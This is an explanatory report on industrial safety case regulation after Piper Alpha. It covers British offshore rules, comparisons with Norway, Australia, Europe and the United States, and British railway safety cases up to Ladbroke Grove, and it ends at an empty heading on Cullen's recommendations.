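Most of the crew went to the accommodation block to wait for evacuation, as they had been trained to do. Smoke and flames kept the helicopters away, and nobody gave the order to leave. Smoke killed 81 people in the block. Most survivors ignored their training and climbed down ropes or jumped into the sea. Of the 226 people on board, 165 died, along with two rescuers.

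### The rules that failed

Britain's offshore safety law also began with an accident. After the drilling rig Sea Gem collapsed in 1965, Parliament passed the Mineral Workings (Offshore Installations) Act 1971, and ministers added detailed regulations on subjects such as construction and emergency procedures. The 1974 Health and Safety at Work Act applied offshore from 1977, but the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for oil production, did most of the enforcement. Private certifying bodies surveyed the structures.

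In 1980 a committee under J. H. Burgoyne, an expert on fires and explosions, recommended goal-setting rules and a single government agency for offshore safety. Most members wanted that agency to be the Department of Energy, but the trade unionists preferred HSE. When Cullen's report came out in November 1990, Labour's energy spokesman, Frank Dobson, cited its finding that the government had done virtually nothing about Burgoyne's main recommendations (Hansard, 1990). The energy secretary, John Wakeham, replied correctly that the government had followed the majority's advice on who should regulate, but he did not explain why the rules had stayed the same.

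Dobson also said the department had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations at the time of the disaster. Cullen had found its inspections superficial and its inspectors "inadequately trained, guided and led". Wakeham pointed out that Cullen had found no evidence that the department put production before safety, and that the department had struggled to recruit specialists whom oil companies also wanted.

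More inspectors doing the same job might not have saved Piper Alpha. The department had already prosecuted Occidental over a death in 1987 that was partly due to the permit system. Occidental pleaded guilty but made no substantial improvement. Its senior managers did not check how the permits worked, and assumed from the lack of complaints that there were no problems. About a year before the disaster, an engineering report warned them that a large gas fire could make evacuation very difficult, but they dismissed such a fire as too unlikely. Under a safety case regime, they would have had to defend that judgement to a regulator.

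### Cullen's recommendations

Cullen used the second part of his inquiry to consider how to regulate offshore safety in future. The industry supported some of the main ideas. In its final submission, the UK Offshore Operators Association asked for a single regulator to replace the existing four bodies, and for audits of how companies managed safety, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *UKOOA Proposes Single Regulatory Entity* (1990).

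Cullen also heard from companies, consultants and the British and Norwegian authorities about quantified risk assessment (QRA), which calculates how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do. Norway's regulator had expected such studies for new platform designs since 1981. In *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases*, Pape (1992) lists Cullen's reasons for recommending it. The risks were high, many people lived on the installations, and the calculations would cost little compared with the platforms. Platforms also resembled one another more than chemical plants did, which presumably makes it easier to apply lessons from one to another.

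Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them on the day of publication. The first was that operators should have to submit a safety case for every installation. The main recommendations became law.

| Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|
| A safety case for each installation (no. 1), accepted by the regulator (nos. 8 and 9) | Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 |
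| Proof that safety objectives had been met, including a temporary refuge (nos. 2 and 4) | The same regulations |
| One regulator, as a separate division of HSE | Offshore Safety Division, April 1991; Offshore Safety Act 1992 |
| Goals in place of most detailed rules | New regulations in 1995 and 1996 |
| Protection for safety representatives against dismissal | Offshore Safety (Protection against Victimisation) Act 1992 |

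The requirement for acceptance was controversial because it went further than the law for chemical sites. Barrell, then head of the new division, defended it in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*. He argued that a chemical company only had to give certain information in its report, whereas an offshore operator had to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate, and that it would be inconsistent to demand a demonstration without saying whether it had succeeded. He also argued that offshore workers needed more assurance because they could not easily get away from an accident. His first argument is less convincing after 1999, when chemical plant operators also had to demonstrate safety but still did not need acceptance.

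Cullen expected some detailed rules to remain. In 1989, before he reported, the Department of Energy ordered operators to fit emergency shutdown valves to their pipelines. This was a sensible use of prescriptive regulation, since the danger was obvious and the remedy was much the same on every platform. Cullen did not want operators to wait for new regulations before studying the risk of fire, the entry of smoke into living quarters, the vulnerability of emergency systems and the means of escape. *One Company's Experience of Formal Safety Assessment* (Wendes, 1992) describes how BP had to assess 28 installations at once.

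### The 1992 regulations

The regulations came into force on 31 May 1993. They covered fixed platforms and mobile installations such as drilling rigs, and required different safety cases at different stages.

| Safety case | Who prepared it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Design of a fixed platform | Operator | Early enough for HSE's comments to affect the design |
| Operation of a fixed platform | Operator | Before operation, with HSE's acceptance |
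| Mobile installation | Owner | Before operation in British waters, with HSE's acceptance |
| Combined operation, such as a rig drilling beside a platform | The operators and owners together | Before the work |
| Abandonment of a fixed platform | Operator | At least six months before decommissioning, with HSE's acceptance |

Each safety case had to show that the company's management system was adequate to comply with safety law, and that the company had arrangements to audit it. The audit requirement addressed one of the main failings at Occidental, where nobody independent had examined the permit system. The company also had to identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluate the risks and reduce them as far as was reasonably practicable. *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* defined major accidents to include a fire that killed or seriously injured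 anyone, serious structural damage, a helicopter collision, and any other work accident that killed or seriously injured at least five people, which could include a dropped crane load.

Acceptance meant that HSE told the company it was "satisfied with the case for health and safety made out" in the document. As Pape stressed, the company was still responsible for the installation's safety. It also had to follow the procedures in the accepted case and revise the case when circumstances changed.

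Owners of existing installations had to submit their safety cases by 30 November 1993, and operating without an accepted case became a crime after 30 November 1995. HSE received 216 cases by the first deadline, according to its *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). By the second, it had accepted 225 and refused none, though many companies first had to promise major improvements, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. HSE had accepted only 89 by the end of March 1995, so it accepted the other 136 in eight months. Some of these were nearly ready in March, but neither HSE nor the industry can have wanted to shut down platforms over late paperwork.

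Managers at drilling companies told researchers that the regime was a response to a fire on a large production platform and had little relevance to drilling. One complained about having to write separate cases for rigs of identical design. Rigs of the same design can differ in crew, location and condition, but repeating the design analysis for each one would add little to safety.

### A place to shelter

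On Piper Alpha, people gathered in the accommodation block without knowing how long it would protect them. The 1992 regulations required a temporary refuge, a place where people can shelter while they decide whether to fight the fire, wait or leave. The safety case had to describe the refuge's facilities for monitoring the incident and organising an evacuation, as well as the protected routes to the refuge and from there to the lifeboats or helicopters.

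Operators had to use quantitative risk assessment to show that the refuge was good enough. HSE's initial benchmark was that the refuge should protect people for at least an hour and fail to do so less than once in 1,000 years. The refuge failed if conditions inside became deadly before people had time to gather, assess the situation and get away.

Suppose a fire threatens a platform's refuge about once in 100 years. Dampers should close to keep smoke out of the ventilation, but they stick open one time in 20. Smoke therefore enters about once in 2,000 years (0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 a year). A fire too severe for the refuge to withstand happens about once in 2,500 years (0.0004 a year). The total is 0.0009 a year, just under the benchmark of 0.001.

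The operator might still have to do more, because the risk also had to be as low as reasonably practicable. A second set of dampers, if it failed independently of the first, would cut the frequency of smoke entering to 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000025 a year. The total would fall to 0.000425, less than half the original figure, and the operator would need a good reason not to fit the second set.

The benchmark, a 1 in 1,000 chance of refuge failure each year, was not very demanding by itself. If 200 installations had only just met it, one refuge would have failed about every five years. If a failure killed everyone inside, a worker who spent half the year on board would have faced a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000 from this cause, half the 1 in 1,000 that HSE treats as the limit for a worker's risk from all causes. Most of the protection therefore had to come from the duty to do better where reasonably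 practicable.

The oil industry objected that HSE had designed the refuge rules around large platforms, and that they made less sense for small or normally unmanned ones. Barrell replied that each operator could propose arrangements suited to its own installation, but that HSE would keep minimum standards. Hudson, in *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators*, describes early safety cases that relied on breathing apparatus after a major fire because the refuge was not good enough.

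It was also unclear how much QRA the rest of the case needed. The regulations required it to be "suitable and sufficient" for certain risks, and Hudson, who worked for HSE, found that some companies took this to mean none at all. But most used it for much more than the refuge. Managers interviewed for the interim evaluation generally found QRA useful for ranking risks and planning maintenance, but some doubted whether the overall death figures were worth the effort. Companies often hired contractors to do the calculations, which could leave their own managers and workers unable to explain or question the results. Pape had warned that a company must build such work into its own decisions.

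### Did workers have enough say?

Cullen thought that safety could hardly improve without the workforce's commitment. The 1992 regulations therefore required companies to consult elected safety representatives about their safety cases, and gave the representatives rights to see those cases.

The unions wanted more than elected committees. In the two years after the disaster, offshore workers had organised protests and strikes over safety and union recognition, and many had lost their jobs. Dobson asked the government to help reverse the "sackings and blacklistings", and said that Cullen had recognised the benefits of union involvement. Wakeham replied that Cullen had rejected any simple equation between union recognition and safety. He thought elected committees gave every worker a voice, including those outside the unions. The 1992 law against victimisation gave the representatives some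 protection, though a worker may find it hard to prove why an employer did not rehire them.

*Paying for the Piper* (1996), by the academics Charles Woolfson, John Foster and Matthias Beck, developed the unions' criticism. It argued that the oil companies had kept control of the reforms, and that goal-setting regulation gave employers too much power when workers had no strong, independent unions to challenge them. The operators' submission to Cullen lends this some support, since they asked for several of the changes the government later made. But a single regulator and compulsory audits can still be good ideas even though the industry approved of them, and Burgoyne had recommended the single regulator and goal-setting rules years earlier.

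The best evidence for the critics comes from HSE's own evaluation, which included a workforce survey by researchers at Aberdeen University. Workers said they felt more confident now that installations needed an accepted safety case. But safety representatives were less likely than other workers to know that management had to consult them. About a third felt inadequately informed about the safety case, and relatively few regularly used any of their rights other than reading it. This was only two years into the new regime, and nobody tested whether representatives chosen by unions would have done better. Still, the companies were plainly involving the workforce less than Cullen had intended.

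### Replacing the old rules

A safety case depends on equipment such as fire pumps and shutdown valves working when needed. Hudson gives an example of how an accepted case can still be wrong about this. One company claimed that its platform could vent an explosion safely, but it had based the claim on the original drawings, and plant added later cast doubt on the result.

Three sets of regulations in 1995 and 1996 replaced much of the older offshore law. One covered management, another fires, explosions and emergencies, and the third design and construction. Some managers feared that the official code accompanying the fire regulations would bring back prescriptive rules and weaken the safety case. Their complaint shows how hard it is to help companies meet a goal without implying that there is only one way to do it.

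The design regulations introduced independent verification. Previously, a certifying body had periodically certified that the installation was fit for use. Now the company had to list the installation's safety-critical elements, meaning the parts whose failure could contribute substantially to a major accident or whose purpose was to prevent or limit one. An independent, competent person would comment on the list, then examine the parts and check that they stayed in good condition. On a platform like Piper Alpha, the list would include the fire pumps and sprinklers as well as the main structure.

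Verification might not have saved Piper Alpha, because Occidental already knew that the sprinklers were blocked and was behind schedule in replacing the pipes. A 1983 audit had also recommended that it stop leaving the fire pumps on manual. An independent verifier can find and record such problems, but someone still has to fix them. HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005* explains that the company remains responsible for running an effective scheme. HSE can inspect the verifiers' work as part of its checks on the company.

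### The 2005 and 2015 versions

New regulations replaced those of 1992 on 6 April 2006 and reduced the number of separate submissions. For a new design, a company now sent HSE a notification instead of a full safety case. HSE did not have to accept the notification, but the company had to take HSE's comments into account. For decommissioning, the company revised its existing case and submitted that for acceptance, according to Mondaq's *New safety case regulations for the offshore oil and gas industry*. Companies also no longer had to resubmit their cases every three years, but had to review them thoroughly at least every five. To strengthen consultation, each case had to summarise how the company had involved safety representatives. This makes it harder to ignore the representatives, but a summary written by the company may not show whether it took their advice.

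The next version followed the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, in which a blowout in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill. The European Union responded in 2013 with a directive that covered environmental damage as well as deaths. Britain implemented it through *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, which took effect on 19 July 2015. Companies now had to cover major environmental incidents that could result from an accident and have a corporate policy for preventing major accidents.

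The 2015 regulations also made HSE and the Secretary of State joint regulators, so that the energy department's environmental staff could assess the risk of pollution. This partly reversed Cullen's move to a single regulator, although HSE remained responsible for workers' safety. Later amendments extended the regulations to offshore carbon storage and hydrogen production, for which HSE is the sole regulator.

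## Which countries adopted offshore safety cases, and why did the United States decline?

Australia adopted safety cases soon after the Cullen report, and New Zealand and the European Union followed later. Norway requires much of the same analysis, but its regulator does not issue a formal acceptance of it. The United States came close to adopting safety cases after the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, when a presidential commission recommended them for the riskiest wells, but the government settled for safety management systems that companies mostly check themselves.

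| Where | What the company prepares | What the regulator does before work starts |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Australia, New Zealand | Safety case | Accepts or refuses it |
| European Union | Report on major hazards | Accepts or refuses it |
| Norway | Risk analyses and an application for consent | Consents to the activity without approving the analyses |
| Canada (Atlantic coast) | Safety plan and an independent certificate of fitness | Authorises the work |
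| United States | Safety and environmental management system | Approves drilling plans and permits, but not the management system |

### Norway's internal control

Norwegian law makes each company responsible for checking its own compliance, an approach called internal control. The regulator issued guidelines on it in 1979, and it became law in 1985. Between those years, the accommodation rig Alexander L. Kielland capsized, killing 123 people.

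A company must analyse its risks, decide how much risk it will accept, and audit itself. It also needs the regulator's consent at certain points, such as before it drills an exploration well or starts up a platform. Consent means the regulator trusts the company to go ahead, not that it agrees with the company's analysis. Norwegian officials feared that approving the analysis would make the state responsible for it. The company cannot decide everything itself. For example, an accidental load expected at least once in 10,000 years must not disable a main safety function such as an escape route.

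The British and Norwegian systems partly overlap, since a British operator also stays responsible after its safety case is accepted and a Norwegian operator cannot start without consent. But HSE has to decide whether the operator's particular argument is good enough, so a weak argument can delay a platform even if the company has a good reputation. Norway relies more on trust between companies, regulators and strong unions, whose safety delegates can stop dangerous work. In 2019 Norway's Auditor General found that the regulator had not always checked whether companies had corrected serious faults.

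### Australia and the Montara blowout

Wilkinson records that Australia decided to adopt the safety case after studying Cullen's report. The states and the Northern Territory enforced it at first, but their expertise varied. In 2005 a national regulator funded by industry levies took over offshore safety, though its remit did not cover everything that could cause a disaster.

On 21 August 2009 a well at the Montara oilfield in the Timor Sea blew out beneath the drilling rig West Atlas. All 69 people on board escaped, but the well leaked oil and gas for more than ten weeks. Months earlier, the operator, PTTEP Australasia, had cemented the bottom of the well badly and had not tested the cement properly. It had planned to fit two pressure-tight caps as a further barrier but fitted only one. When the rig returned to finish the well, the crew removed that cap, leaving little except the bad cement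 and the fluid in the well to hold back the oil.

The rig had an accepted safety case, but the Northern Territory's resources department was mainly responsible for overseeing the design and condition of the well, and had approved the drilling programme. The official inquiry concluded that the department should not have approved the programme and had not been a diligent regulator. It found the law largely sufficient and blamed the way officials had applied it.

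That assessment is a little too favourable to the law, which had divided responsibility for a single hazard between two regulators. A blowout is one of the main ways a drilling crew can die, so a safety regulator needs authority over both the well and the rig. The government gave the national regulator responsibility for well integrity in 2011 and for environmental management in 2012, when the regulator became the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority. Australia remade its offshore safety regulations in 2024 but kept the requirement for an accepted safety case.

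### Europe, Canada and New Zealand

After Deepwater Horizon, the European Commission considered writing its own detailed rules for offshore drilling. Steinzor (2011) reports in *Lessons from the North Sea* that the British industry's trade association was "extremely concerned". The directive the EU adopted in 2013 was closer to the British system. An operator must submit a report on major hazards and may not operate until the authorities accept it. Governments must also keep safety regulation separate from licensing and revenue, with some allowance for countries that have few platforms. Norway maintains that the directive does not apply to its continental shelf.

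Britain already had most of this, but the directive still added to its rules. Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, count 17 regulations in the 1992 version and 41 in the 2015 version. They doubt that anyone checked whether the older rules were still useful before adding new ones. Safety cases of more than 800 pages now have to cover windows, lavatories and other matters that have little to do with major accidents. Thompson and Taylor work for a consultancy in this field, and the system they criticise brings their profession work.

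New Zealand tightened its law after an explosion at the Pike River coal mine killed 29 men in 2010, and regulations in 2013 required offshore installations to have an accepted safety case. Canada, which lost 84 people when the rig Ocean Ranger sank in 1982, relies on a safety plan that the operator submits when applying for authorisation. In 2024 it replaced several older, more prescriptive regulations for its Atlantic waters with a more goal-based set, but it still does not require a British-style safety case.

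### What the American commission recommended

The Macondo well blew out on 20 April 2010 while BP was drilling it from the Deepwater Horizon rig. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, also leased out the seabed and collected the revenue, much as Britain's Department of Energy had been responsible for both production and safety before Piper Alpha.

In January 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling recommended an independent safety agency within the Interior Department. It also recommended that operators write safety cases, at first only for high-risk areas. These included the Arctic, areas with complex geology, and water more than 5,000 feet deep, which is about the depth at the Macondo well.

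The commission wanted to keep prescriptive regulation and add safety cases to it. It asked for stricter rules on subjects such as well design, at least as rigorous as those of other oil-producing countries. Much of the later argument treated prescriptive rules and safety cases as alternatives.

### Why the government chose management systems

The government had issued a different reform three months before the commission reported. BOEMRE's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010) required every offshore operator to have a safety and environmental management system (SEMS). BOEMRE, the renamed Minerals Management Service, had been working on the rule since 2006, so it could finish the work within months of the disaster.

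The rule required operators to follow an existing standard of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association. The standard covers hazard analysis, changes to equipment, training, audits and other parts of safety management. Federal law encourages agencies to adopt private standards of this kind. Most commenters on the proposal wanted safety management systems to stay voluntary, and said that the industry's safety record was excellent. BOEMRE replied that voluntary adoption was declining. Operators responsible for 98 per cent of production had reported having such a system in 1998, but the figure was about 60 per cent in 2006.

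*The Role of the Regulator* (Weaver, 2014) describes SEMS as meant to mimic many of the principles of North Sea safety cases. The main omission is that an American operator, though it must analyse its hazards, does not have to convince the regulator that its precautions are good enough before it starts work. Auditors check the system later, and under the 2010 rule they could be the company's own staff. James Watson, who ran the offshore safety agency in 2012, said the agency would do very few audits itself because, if it did more, companies might leave some of the management to the government.

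Timing explains why SEMS came first, but not why the United States stopped there. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2010 that would have required safety cases for new drilling, but it never became law. In *Explaining "Safety Case"*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2012), a leading supporter of safety cases, describes two further obstacles. He thought parts of the reform needed legislation from a deadlocked Congress. The White House budget office also expects agencies to show in figures that a new regulation's benefits exceed its costs, which is very hard when the accidents it is meant to prevent may happen only once in several decades.

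### American changes since 2025

The Interior Department eventually split the old agency, giving leasing to one bureau and safety to another, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE). In July 2026 it merged the two again as the Marine Minerals Administration, according to *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026). The Department of the Interior (2026) says the merger will improve coordination and keep all existing protections. Australia also combined several functions in one regulator after Montara, but it left the award of drilling rights to a separate body. The American split had removed less of the conflict of interest than the commission wanted, and the merger brings that conflict back.

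BSEE's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) includes a plan to update SEMS from the 2004 edition of the industry standard to the 2019 edition, with new provisions on cybersecurity and audits. It also proposes that future offshore regulations expire after five years unless the department extends them. If both plans go ahead, the new SEMS rule might have an expiry date.

Other proposals would loosen existing rules. Operators would get 120 days instead of 90 to begin investigating the failure of a blowout preventer, the stack of valves meant to seal a well in an emergency, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*. Schuler (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules* that the department proposed in August to relax its rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. The Arctic was one of the places where the commission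 had wanted safety cases first.

### The Chevron refinery fire

A second attempt to bring safety cases to the United States began onshore, after a corroded pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, on 6 August 2012. The leak formed a vapour cloud that caught fire. Nineteen workers narrowly escaped, and about 15,000 people nearby sought medical treatment. Chevron's own specialists had repeatedly recommended closer inspection of pipes of this kind.

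The Chemical Safety Board, a small federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, saw a weakness in both the company and the law. It required refineries to analyse their hazards, but not to reduce the risks to any particular level or defend the analysis to a regulator. In December 2013 the board's staff published a draft report urging California to adopt safety cases for refineries.

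The three board members met in Richmond in January 2014. The chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, supported the draft, but Beth Rosenberg and Mark Griffon voted to delay it for further study. The United Steelworkers, the main refinery union, preferred strengthening the existing rules. Later that year the board approved a revised report that kept much of the draft's substance. In it, the board asked California to require a fuller written hazard analysis, have competent officials review it, and give the regulator steady funding.

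California's new refinery rules took effect in October 2017. Companies must study how each process could corrode or otherwise damage its equipment, and must consider removing a hazard before they rely on alarms or procedures to control it. Workers have a larger role and can stop unsafe work. These rules directly address the failures at Richmond, but a refinery still does not need the regulator to accept its safety argument before it operates.

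### The case for goal-setting law

Supporters of safety cases argue, as the Robens committee did, that detailed rules cannot keep up with new technology. Macondo is a good example. According to the National Academies, the commission found that federal regulations did not address all the risks of BP's procedure for temporarily closing the well. An operator with a general duty to control every major hazard cannot use the lack of a specific rule as an excuse.

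Hopkins adds that the general duty makes the regulator's demands harder to resist. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, federal inspectors proposed a further $87 million in fines, partly because old relief valves did not meet an industry standard. BP answered that the standard was only a recommendation and that most refineries did not apply it to old valves. Under a British-style duty, BP would have had to show that replacing the valves was not reasonably practicable.

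American law has general duties too, but they do not work well for major hazards. The main one covers recognised dangers that are "likely" to cause death or serious harm. A refinery has several layers of protection, so removing one may make a disaster ten times more likely but still unlikely. The offshore statute contains a broader duty, but Hopkins found no suggestion that anyone would use it to prosecute BP over Macondo.

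### The case against

Rena Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland, made the fullest case against importing the British system. In a blog post for the Center for Progressive Reform, she called it essentially self-regulatory and noted that industry consultants had promoted it. American oil companies were less keen than the consultants. Ken Arnold, an engineer who spoke at an industry conference in Houston in 2010, said the industry did not need "another level of analysis and documentation".

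Steinzor's most convincing objection concerns staff. The federal government had about 55 inspectors for 3,500 offshore facilities, or one for every 63. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010) put the British ratio at about one to three. Hopkins agrees that a safety case is of little use unless a competent regulator challenges it, and thinks the regulator would have to pay much higher salaries to recruit competent staff. The commission's plan to begin with the riskiest areas would have reduced the task, and a levy like Australia's could have funded it. But Steinzor correctly predicted that Congress would not provide the kind of regulator Hopkins had in mind.

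Even with a stronger regulator, the North Sea had serious problems. HSE inspected about 100 installations in the mid-2000s and judged more than half to be in poor physical condition. The ventilation systems meant to keep smoke and gas out of temporary refuges failed to some degree in 64 per cent of tests. This is strong evidence that an accepted safety case does not keep equipment in good order. Like Buncefield, it also shows why inspectors have to visit sites.

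Steinzor also argued that Britain undervalues workers' lives because it accepts a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 and expects companies to spend only £1 million (then about $1.6 million) to save a life, when the US Environmental Protection Agency was using $8.8 million. This argument misreads both British figures. The 1 in 1,000 risk is an upper limit, as one of Steinzor's footnotes acknowledges, and the £1 million leaves out the allowance for gross disproportion. Steinzor reports that offshore this allowance usually multiplies the figure by six, which gives £6 million, or about $9.5 million.

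The British ceiling is still high. Someone who faced a 1 in 1,000 risk every year for 45 years would have about a 4 per cent chance of being killed (1 − 0.999⁴⁵ ≈ 0.044). According to Steinzor, American limits on benzene, which causes leukaemia, leave a risk of up to about 1 per cent over the same period, and the regulator calls even that risk significant.

A better objection is that the public cannot normally read an offshore safety case, whereas anyone can read American pollution permits. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the operator's argument is sound or whether the regulator challenged it properly. Wilkinson, who defends the system, accepts that the process should be more transparent. But a legislature could require safety cases without keeping them secret. Contra Costa County, which includes Richmond, already invited public comment on its refineries' safety plans.

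As an alternative, Steinzor wanted the government to require the best available "failsafe" technology and to bring high-profile lawsuits, including criminal cases, against companies that cause disasters. Macondo is an awkward example for the first idea because the well had a blowout preventer, which the National Academies concluded that industry and government had both wrongly trusted to be fail-safe. Lawsuits can deter negligence, but a company that thinks a blowout is nearly impossible may not worry much about being sued. A general duty would also make such prosecutions easier, so Steinzor's second idea is compatible with a safety case.

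The last objection is that a system based on words like "reasonably practicable" would not suit the United States, because companies and regulators there are too quick to go to court. Each acceptance or refusal of a safety case would be a government decision that a company or an environmental group could challenge. Texas City shows that detailed standards also lead to long legal disputes. American reactor licensing already depends on a regulator judging a company's safety analysis, mostly in public. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has detailed criteria and a large specialist staff, funded mostly by fees from the industry. The offshore regulator had nothing comparable, and Congress was unlikely to provide it.

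## Why did Britain's railways adopt safety cases and then give them up?

Britain's railway companies had to write safety cases for only twelve years, from 1994 to 2006. The requirement began when the government split up British Rail, the state company that ran both the track and the trains, and ended when Britain adopted a European system of safety certificates. The inquiry into the Clapham Junction collision of 1988 did not ask for safety cases, although histories often link the requirement to that collision.

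### Clapham Junction

At 8.10 am on 12 December 1988, a crowded commuter train from Poole ran into the back of another near Clapham Junction station in London, then hit an empty train coming the other way. The driver in front had stopped to report an apparent signal fault. The official inquiry's report, *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989), recorded 35 dead and nearly 500 injured.

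The stationary train should have cut off an electric current, turning the signal behind it red. Two weeks earlier, a technician rewiring the signal had left an old wire connected at one end and loose at the other. Further work the day before the crash disturbed the wire, and the loose end touched its old terminal. Current then flowed through the wire even when a train was on the line, so the signal did not turn red.

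The technician had taken one day off in the previous 13 weeks. Working for weeks without a break was part of the culture in some areas of the railway, according to the accident investigators' much later *Serious irregularity at Cardiff East Junction*. Hidden called testing "the last defence". Someone other than the installer should have counted the wires at each terminal and compared them with the drawing, but nobody did. British Rail's own investigations suggested that the bad practices were confined to its Southern Region. Even so, according to Modern Railways' *A temporary wire left in place was the cause of the August accident*, the findings destroyed the confidence of senior signal engineers, who had always seen themselves as the guardians of safety.

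Hidden also examined how British Rail decided what to spend on safety. The old signalling at Clapham dated from 1936. Managers had known since the late 1970s that it needed replacing, but they approved the money only in 1984, after several dangerous failures. Hidden wanted British Rail and the Department of Transport to study how they appraised an investment's safety benefits, which an ordinary commercial appraisal could easily undervalue.

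He also wanted British Rail to install automatic train protection (ATP), which brakes a train if its driver is about to pass a red signal, across the network within five years. ATP would not have prevented Clapham, where the signal was wrong. British Rail was already committed to ATP, the transport secretary told MPs (Hansard, 1989). But a 1994 study estimated that fitting it everywhere would cost about £14 million for each death prevented, more than ten times the value HSE placed on preventing a death even in 2003. Ministers accepted that this was too much, and ATP remained on two trial routes. Hidden had also wanted better appraisal, which in this case counted against his recommendation on ATP.

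### Splitting track from trains

When British Rail ran both the trains and the track, its managers could settle questions about them among themselves. Under the Railways Act 1993, a new company, Railtrack, took control of the track and signals in April 1994. About 25 companies eventually ran the passenger trains, and others leased them the trains or maintained the track.

Identifying some dangers now required information from more than one company. Suppose an operator wants to introduce a train that travels at 100 mph (44.7 metres per second) and slows by 0.75 metres per second every second when it brakes. It needs 44.7² ÷ (2 × 0.75), or about 1,330 metres, to stop. If the warning signal is only 1,200 metres before the red signal, the train will overrun the red by about 130 metres even if the driver brakes at the warning. The operator knows how well the train brakes and Railtrack knows where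 the signals are, so someone has to combine the two facts and decide whether to slow the train, improve its brakes or move the signal.

*The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* came into force a month before Railtrack took over the network. Railtrack and every train or station operator had to prepare a safety case. Each case set out the company's safety policy, risk assessment, safety management system and risk controls, according to a summary on computer scientist Chris Johnson's website.

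Under an arrangement known as the cascade, HSE accepted Railtrack's safety case and Railtrack accepted the operators' cases. HSE also saw the operators' cases, but mainly to check that Railtrack had considered them properly. Railtrack had to explain in its case how it would judge the operators' cases and make sure that operators followed them.

Railtrack had to be satisfied only that an operator's arrangements would allow Railtrack to meet its own legal duties, not that the operator was safe in every respect. That was a reasonable test for a problem such as braking distance, but it was less suitable for judging how well an operator trained its drivers, because Railtrack had no particular expertise in running trains.

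The cascade made some sense because Railtrack knew the network better than any inspector did, and a collision on its track could ruin it. The cascade also fitted the Robens committee's view that the companies creating the risks should manage them. But Railtrack earned most of its income from the operators' access charges, so it could lose money by refusing a case. It also wrote many of the industry's safety standards, and an operator facing an expensive demand might reasonably wonder whether Railtrack was trying to avoid paying for a change to the track. After its shares went on sale in 1996, Railtrack also had private investors to satisfy.

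| Regulations | Company in charge of the track | Train operators |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Safety case accepted by HSE | Safety case accepted by Railtrack |
| 2000 | Safety case accepted by HSE | Safety case accepted by HSE |
| 2006 | Safety authorisation from the rail regulator | Safety certificate from the rail regulator |

### Southall

On 19 September 1997 a Great Western express from Swansea ran through signals at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train crossing its path. Seven passengers died. The driver had been packing his bag, according to Railway Gazette, and neither of the two systems that might have prevented the crash was switched on.

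One was the automatic warning system (AWS), which sounds a horn when a train approaches a signal at caution or red and applies the brakes if the driver does not respond. Staff had reported a fault in it, but nobody had repaired it. Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems* notes that before the crash, Great Western had almost ten AWS faults a week, and trains often ran with the equipment off. The other was ATP, which the train carried because Great Western's main line was one of the trial routes.

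Great Western was responsible for the broken equipment, but the signaller who let the freight train cross worked for Railtrack. The driver who switched off the AWS that morning should have reported it so that signallers could take extra precautions, but did not. This was a failure at the boundary between the two companies, which the safety cases were supposed to control. Rules for passing on the information existed, but they depended on a driver making a report, and trains were still allowed to run without the equipment.

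A court fined Great Western £1.5 million. In August 1999 the government issued regulations requiring the train protection and warning system, a cheaper alternative to ATP that would automatically brake trains at the more dangerous signals. Railway Gazette put the cost to Railtrack and the leasing companies at £200 million or more. Ministers chose a prescriptive rule for a hazard that every operator shared, instead of waiting for each company to justify the system in its own safety case.

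### Ladbroke Grove

The new equipment was not yet in place on 5 October 1999, when a Thames Trains driver leaving Paddington passed a red signal, SN109, at Ladbroke Grove. The train hit a Great Western express almost head-on, and 31 people died. It was the ninth time in just over five years that a driver had passed SN109 at red, according to Thompsons' *Cullen 2 Railtrack 0*.

SN109 was one of several signals side by side on a gantry above the tracks. Overhead electrical equipment partly blocked drivers' view of it, and its lights had an unusual layout. On the morning of the crash, low sunlight probably made the lights harder to read. Great Western's safety director had written to Railtrack in 1998 asking what it would do about the signal. Railtrack's procedures called for a committee to examine whether drivers could see a signal properly, but Railtrack never convened one for SN109 after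 the earlier incidents.

Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, also led this one. In his first report, published in June 2001, he blamed Railtrack's failure on incompetent management and inadequate procedures. He also criticised HSE's railway inspectors for not pursuing known problems vigorously enough and for trusting the companies too much.

The Thames Trains driver had qualified about two weeks before the crash. Railtrack had accepted Thames's safety case, which described how the company trained its drivers, but the actual training was much weaker than it described. The driver's main instructor did not think that teaching the routes was part of the job. Cullen found no sign that anyone had warned the driver about SN109's history. The safety case described the training Thames intended to give, but a reader would have had to talk to instructors and trainees to find out what they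 actually did.

The conflict of interest may have made Railtrack less willing to challenge Thames over its training, but it does not explain why Railtrack failed to fix signal SN109. Railtrack owned the signal, and HSE, an independent body with no financial reason to be lenient, had accepted Railtrack's own safety case.

### What Cullen recommended

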